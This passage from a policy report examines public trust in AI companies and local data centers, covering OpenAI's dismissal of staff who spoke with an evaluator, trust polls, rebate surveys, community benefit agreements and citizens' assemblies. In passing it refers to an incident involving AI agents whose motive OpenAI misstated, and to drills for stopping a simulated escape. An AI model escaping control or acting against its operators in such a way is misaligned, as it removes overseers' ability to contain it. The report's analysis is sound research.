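- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. The company had granted that access for recruiting, according to Wang, and its IT staff had not completed a request to remove it.
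- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company might use the dismissals to justify limiting METR's access, and said current employees were afraid to speak up.

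Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while honestly trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The public evidence doesn't show which happened here.

OpenAI is denying an accusation about its integrity, which was the better response in the 2004 experiment as long as no evidence of guilt emerged. But a denial without specific reasons is hard to evaluate. Employers can have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, so the best solution might be for an outsider to examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who believe otherwise may tell the next investigator less, so OpenAI has a reason to explain clearly what staff may share with evaluators.

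### Did any poll measure the effect?

No published poll seems to have measured how the break-in or the dismissals affected trust in OpenAI. On November 13, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans about AI leaders as a group, so it can't separate OpenAI from its rivals. It also can't show whether trust changed, because it is a single poll taken after both events. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but that measures support for a policy rather than trust in OpenAI.

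A simple before-and-after comparison would also be misleading, because trust in AI was already falling. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Opinion of OpenAI had become more partisan too, so Republicans and Democrats might interpret the same scandal differently. The company's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026).

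Existing surveys could still help measure how the break-in affected trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a national survey that ran from July 5 to August 1, so researchers could compare people who answered before July 21 with similar people who answered afterwards. Morning Consult could compare the change in net trust in ChatGPT with the change for rival chatbots. That second comparison would understate the loss of trust if the break-in lowered trust in every AI company.

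### Steps for responding to a failure

The evidence for the following steps is uneven, and most of it comes from outside AI.

1. Stop the harm and warn everyone affected. Nobody seems to have tested whether this raises trust, but people need the warning to protect themselves.
2. Disclose the failure before someone else does, and separate what is known from what is a guess. Several experiments support disclosing first, though none of them involved a serious failure by an AI company. The advice about guesses rests on cases such as OpenAI's mistaken account of the agents' motive.
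3. Accept responsibility, and don't deny anything that later evidence might confirm. Experiments with people support this fairly well, especially for failures of competence. The robot experiments suggest that an apology will do less after repeated failures.
4. Make a costly change and show its progress. The experiments on penalties and on Boston's website support this. A company should name a result that outsiders can check, such as how quickly its staff stop a simulated escape.
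5. Let an independent investigator examine the whole failure, including the company's own conduct, and publish the findings. The Gujarat experiment showed that independence makes auditors more truthful, but no study shows that an investigation of an AI company restores public trust.
6. Tell employees in writing what they may share with the investigator, and protect those who follow the rules. This has no experimental evidence behind it. The case for it is that an investigator learns less from frightened staff.
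7. Measure trust among the people affected as well as the general public, and compare it with trust in similar organizations. Methods for this are well established. If trust recovers before the company has fixed the problem, the response has produced overtrust.

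## How to give people a say and a share of the benefits

An organization can also try to earn trust before anything goes wrong. Most attempts assume that people accept a decision more readily when the procedure behind it was fair and when they share in the gains. Researchers have tested both assumptions mainly by studying wind farms, waste sites and other facilities that few people want nearby.

### Fair procedures

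Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, regardless of who gains from it. In a fair procedure, decision-makers give people honest information in time to use it, let them speak, and take what they say into account.

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which students had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People evidently value being heard for its own sake, so a consultation can make an organization seem fairer whether it is sincere or purely for show. The students had little at stake, though, and residents who discover that a public hearing was a formality may react much worse.

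Research on real projects supports this. Jeremy Firestone and colleagues (2018) analyzed a survey of Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. People who thought the planning process was fair had more positive attitudes to the turbines, and the best predictor of perceived fairness was whether the developer had been open with them. However, people who like the turbines may remember the planning process more kindly.

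In experiments, Bart Terwel and colleagues (2010) described decisions about storing carbon dioxide underground and varied whether the decision makers had listened to interest groups. Participants trusted the decision makers more, and were more willing to accept the decision, when the groups had been heard. The participants had not been consulted themselves, so listening to some people can apparently build trust among others who had no say.

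### Sharing the gains

People have good reason to care who benefits from a data center. In the Virginia comparison of four kinds of facility, data centers were the only kind whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, as Cole reports. (That comparison had only 809 respondents, or about 200 per facility, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.)

Community ownership seems to increase support for a project. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen found in 2010 that residents of Gigha, a Scottish island whose community owns its wind turbines, liked wind power more than people in nearby Kintyre did, where companies own the turbines. But the islanders had chosen to build their turbines, so they may have been keener on wind power from the start.

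Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a project. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When they repeated the question with an offer of yearly compensation, in most versions thousands of dollars per person, acceptance fell to 24.6%. They attribute the drop to people seeing the decision as a sale rather than a civic duty. They found little sign that the offer had made people think the repository was more dangerous.

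This result may not apply to data centers. Swiss residents could see storing the country's waste as a duty, but hardly anyone feels a duty to host a private company's computers. People can also vote differently from how they answer a survey. In 1994, voters in the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen approved a repository that came with large yearly payments to the village, though the canton's voters later blocked it.

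### What would it cost to buy support?

In June 2026, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every local resident. Asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to accept the data center, they gave a median answer of $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million.

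General consent costs far more than a majority, because it requires paying enough to satisfy the most reluctant people rather than just the person in the middle. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis that seems to use an early part of the same survey, finds a median price of $5,000 across everyone when existing supporters, about 18% of the sample, are counted as asking for nothing.

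The table applies these answers to a county of 24,000 people, the size implied by the institute's estimate that paying everyone $10,000 would cost $240 million. It assumes that local opinion matches the national sample and that the $10,000 median includes the people who asked for the most.

| Rebate per resident | Total cost | Adults in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 18% |
| $5,000 | $120 million | 50% |
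| $10,000 | $240 million | 59% |
| $1 million | $24 billion | 82% |

Doubling the cost from $120 million to $240 million adds only 9 points of support. Even $24 billion would leave 18% of adults unpersuaded, or more than 3,000 people in a county of this size. Even if they lost a vote, they could sue, campaign against the officials who approved the project, or stop trusting the county.

A majority can also outvote the people who suffer most. Suppose noise costs each of the 200 households nearest the site $40,000, and a household of two gets $10,000 in rebates. The rebate may persuade a majority of the county's voters, but a two-person household near the site would still be $30,000 worse off. The nearest households need a separate offer or a quieter building.

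The same rebate also appeals most to people with less money. The median price was $10,000 among people with household incomes under $75,000, $25,000 among those with $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 among those with more than $150,000. A company that paid everyone the same amount would win over poorer residents first, and could easily assume they approved of the project when in fact they needed the money.

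All these prices are rough. Telling respondents that a company is "willing to negotiate" encourages them to start with a high bid, and one asked for 10^308 dollars. Other errors make the prices too low. One person who strongly opposed a data center entered −$1, which probably meant that no payment would be enough but would count as the lowest price in the survey.

Support cost far less in a poll that offered people a specific benefit. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, describes a poll by David Shor in which 31% supported a local data center and 44% opposed it. When the data center came with a 10% cut in property taxes, support rose to 59% and opposition fell to 18%. In the Virginia survey, it would take a $10,000 rebate to reach the same level of support. On a $3,000 tax bill, the cut is worth $300 a year and would take about 33 years to add up to $10,000.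 People may name a much higher price than they would accept if someone made them an offer. A tax cut may also feel less like a bribe, because it looks like a normal result of having a large new taxpayer in town.

The Revolving Door Project objects that Shor seems to have made up the 10% figure. If a real project could cut taxes by only 1%, we can't learn much from the poll about how people would respond to it. A better study would offer each person a randomly chosen, realistic amount and ask for a yes or no.

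The institute has since tested what people want companies to spend money on. Its National Security Institute overview describes a randomized experiment with four conditions that measured opinion before and after, but doesn't give the results. Even clear results would show only which kind of investment people prefer when they imagine receiving it, not whether they would believe a company that offered it.

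### Promises people can enforce

Many people doubt that they would see the benefits. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) describes an online discussion that Third Way, a centrist think tank, held with 100 swing voters in June. Most were open to data centers if they believed their communities would get what developers promised, but they did not believe it. One complained that large companies take tax breaks and then "do not follow through with the jobs". The participants objected less to the size of the offer than to its credibility. Third Way calls the findings directional, since 100 people can't represent the country, but the discussion is useful for showing how people reason.

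Making a promise enforceable can make it worth more to residents at little extra cost to an honest developer. If residents think there is a 30% chance that a developer will pay each of them a promised $10,000, the promise is worth $3,000 to each. If the developer puts the money in an account that the town controls, and residents now think the chance is 95%, the promise is worth $9,500. A developer that meant to pay loses only the use of the money for a while, but one that meant to break its promise loses $10,000 per resident. Refusing to set the money aside is therefore some evidence that a developer doesn't intend to pay.

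Most voters seem to want data center developers' promise to pay for new power to be legally enforceable. In March 2026, several large developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with the White House, promising to pay for the new power generation they need. The pledge is not legally binding, as TechSpot points out. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,010 registered voters in which 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge law and 15% thought the voluntary version was enough.

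The wording probably helped the binding option, which mentioned protecting ratepayers but did not mention any drawbacks, though that is unlikely to explain a ratio of four to one. The same survey's finding that 56% supported the pledge is harder to interpret, because the question described it as "requiring" companies to generate their own electricity. Respondents learned only later that the pledge was voluntary, so some of the 56% may have thought they were supporting a legal requirement.

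Other polls suggest that commitments matter. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental harm. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* reports that the August poll by ITIF and Public First found overwhelming support for requiring data centers to pay their full electricity costs and for giving residents a binding vote on local projects. Such a vote would let residents reject a project as well as comment on it.

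### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises jobs, money, limits on noise or other benefits to local groups or a local government, often in return for their support. In the Rainey Center's survey, 66% of respondents favored requiring data center operators to sign one before construction. A speaker on a Brookings (2026) panel advised communities to make sure these agreements cover jobs, tax revenue, energy, water and noise, and to negotiate early rather than wait for "a firestorm".

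Signing an agreement does not ensure that anyone keeps it. The developer of Atlantic Yards, a large project in Brooklyn, signed one in 2005 that required it to hire an independent monitor, but it never did. Some of the groups that signed had received money from the developer, which gave them a reason not to complain. By contrast, Leland Saito and Jonathan Truong (2015) found that the developer of L.A. Live, an entertainment district in Los Angeles, had delivered much of what it promised in a 2001 agreement. They did not study whether residents came to trust the developer. No published study seems to have checked either delivery or trust for a data center agreement.

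Before signing, a town can ask:

- whether each promise has a number and a date, so that "local jobs" becomes, for example, 40 permanent jobs for county residents within two years;
- who measures the results, and whether the developer can dismiss them;
- who can sue, and what the developer loses if it fails;
- whether the promises still bind a company that buys the site.

The town should also avoid promises that the developer cannot keep. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng studied local economies after data centers opened, according to Georgia Tech. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, but in less populous counties the wider gains in jobs and wages were negligible (Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*). A rural county would probably do better to negotiate for tax revenue, cheaper power or protected water than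 for a jobs boom. If a developer promises a boom that never comes, residents will distrust the next developer too.

Money and contracts also can't settle every objection, such as worries about quality of life that the Salata Institute reports. Virginia has had large data centers for years, yet the share of its voters who would be comfortable with a new one in their community has fallen to 35%, according to a poll reported in The Spokesman-Review.

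### Late consultation, secrecy and bribes

Consultation is least useful once the decision is final. When officials have already sold the land and agreed to the tax break, residents can influence little beyond minor details. They may also lose the chance to speak at all. In Orangetown, New York, the planning board abruptly canceled a meeting about a proposed data center, so residents who had planned to object there rallied outside the town hall (Fortune (2026)). The board may have had an ordinary reason to cancel, but people who already suspect a deal are unlikely to assume so.

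Secrecy agreements make such suspicions reasonable. Developers often ask local officials to sign them, partly to stop landowners from raising prices and rivals from learning their plans. But officials who sign can't answer residents' questions, and residents can't check what they are told. Researchers interviewed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe found that information was hard to get in every case they studied, sometimes even the name of the company behind the project.

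In a Virginia poll reported by Augusta Free Press, 88% said local governments should not keep details of data center projects secret. Few people would defend secrecy when asked like that, so the figure doesn't show how many would oppose a short delay in disclosure while a company buys land. A reasonable compromise would be secrecy agreements that never cover water, power, noise or tax breaks and that always expire well before the first public hearing.

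Payments can make matters worse if they look like an attempt to buy people's silence. Marie Leer Jørgensen and colleagues (2020) studied wind projects in Denmark, where the law required developers to compensate neighbors and offer them shares, and found that some residents saw the schemes as bribery. A payment is more likely to look like a bribe if the developer offers it privately, only to critics, or on condition that they stop objecting. It should look more like compensation if a public rule sets the amount according to the harm, and if opponents get the same as supporters. Researchers could test this by describing the same payment to everyone and varying only those conditions.

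### Citizens' assemblies

A town can hold a vote on a data center, but it is harder to give the public a say in how AI works or what governments allow it to do. One method is a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened an assembly of 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends.

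The panel gave its recommendations to the government. It had little chance of changing the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on the main terms the previous December. Its influence therefore depended on later policy. Asking the 60 members whether their trust had risen would not measure trust among the other 11 million or so Belgians, most of whom probably never heard of the panel.

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested how outsiders react to assemblies by describing political decisions to 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was highest when the government followed an assembly's advice, lower when elected politicians decided without an assembly, and lowest when the government rejected an assembly's advice. The experiment was not about AI companies, but it suggests that an organization should say in advance which decisions are open and should not ask for advice it is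 unlikely to take.

### Public dialogues on health data

Mary Tully and colleagues (2018) ran two citizens' juries in England on who should have access to patient records. The 34 jurors heard from experts on both sides for three days. At the end, 33 supported using records for public benefit, and most of them wanted patients to be able to opt out. During the discussions, 17 jurors became more willing to share data widely and two became more cautious.

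So people can become more favorable to sharing data once they are informed, at least if they spend three days on the subject, which few ever will. Willingness to share data isn't quite the same as trust, though, and the jurors' change of mind did not prevent the mass opt-outs of 2021. A health service that wants to reassure people who weren't on the jury needs to adopt conditions the jury asked for, tell patients which ones it adopted, and then check whether opt-outs change.

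### Letting the public write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a set of written principles for training a model, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

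About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in nine social categories, such as age and disability. A company can therefore use public input without making its model less capable, at least on those tests.

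The participants had a say, but Anthropic's researchers decided how to turn statements into principles, and the company could ignore the results. It later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with feedback from outside experts. OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave, and in 2025 it made some changes to its published rules as a result.

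Anthropic's experiment measured how the models behaved, not whether participants or anyone else trusted the company more. The Singapore experiment by Prissé and colleagues gives some reason to think trust could rise, since people gave better grades to imaginary companies that considered society and customers' feedback. But those participants had no reason to doubt that the companies listened. Anthropic could test the effect on outsiders by telling one random group of Americans about the 1,000 participants, telling a second group the same thing and how few of the participants' proposals it had adopted, and comparing both groups' trust in the company with that of a third group told neither.
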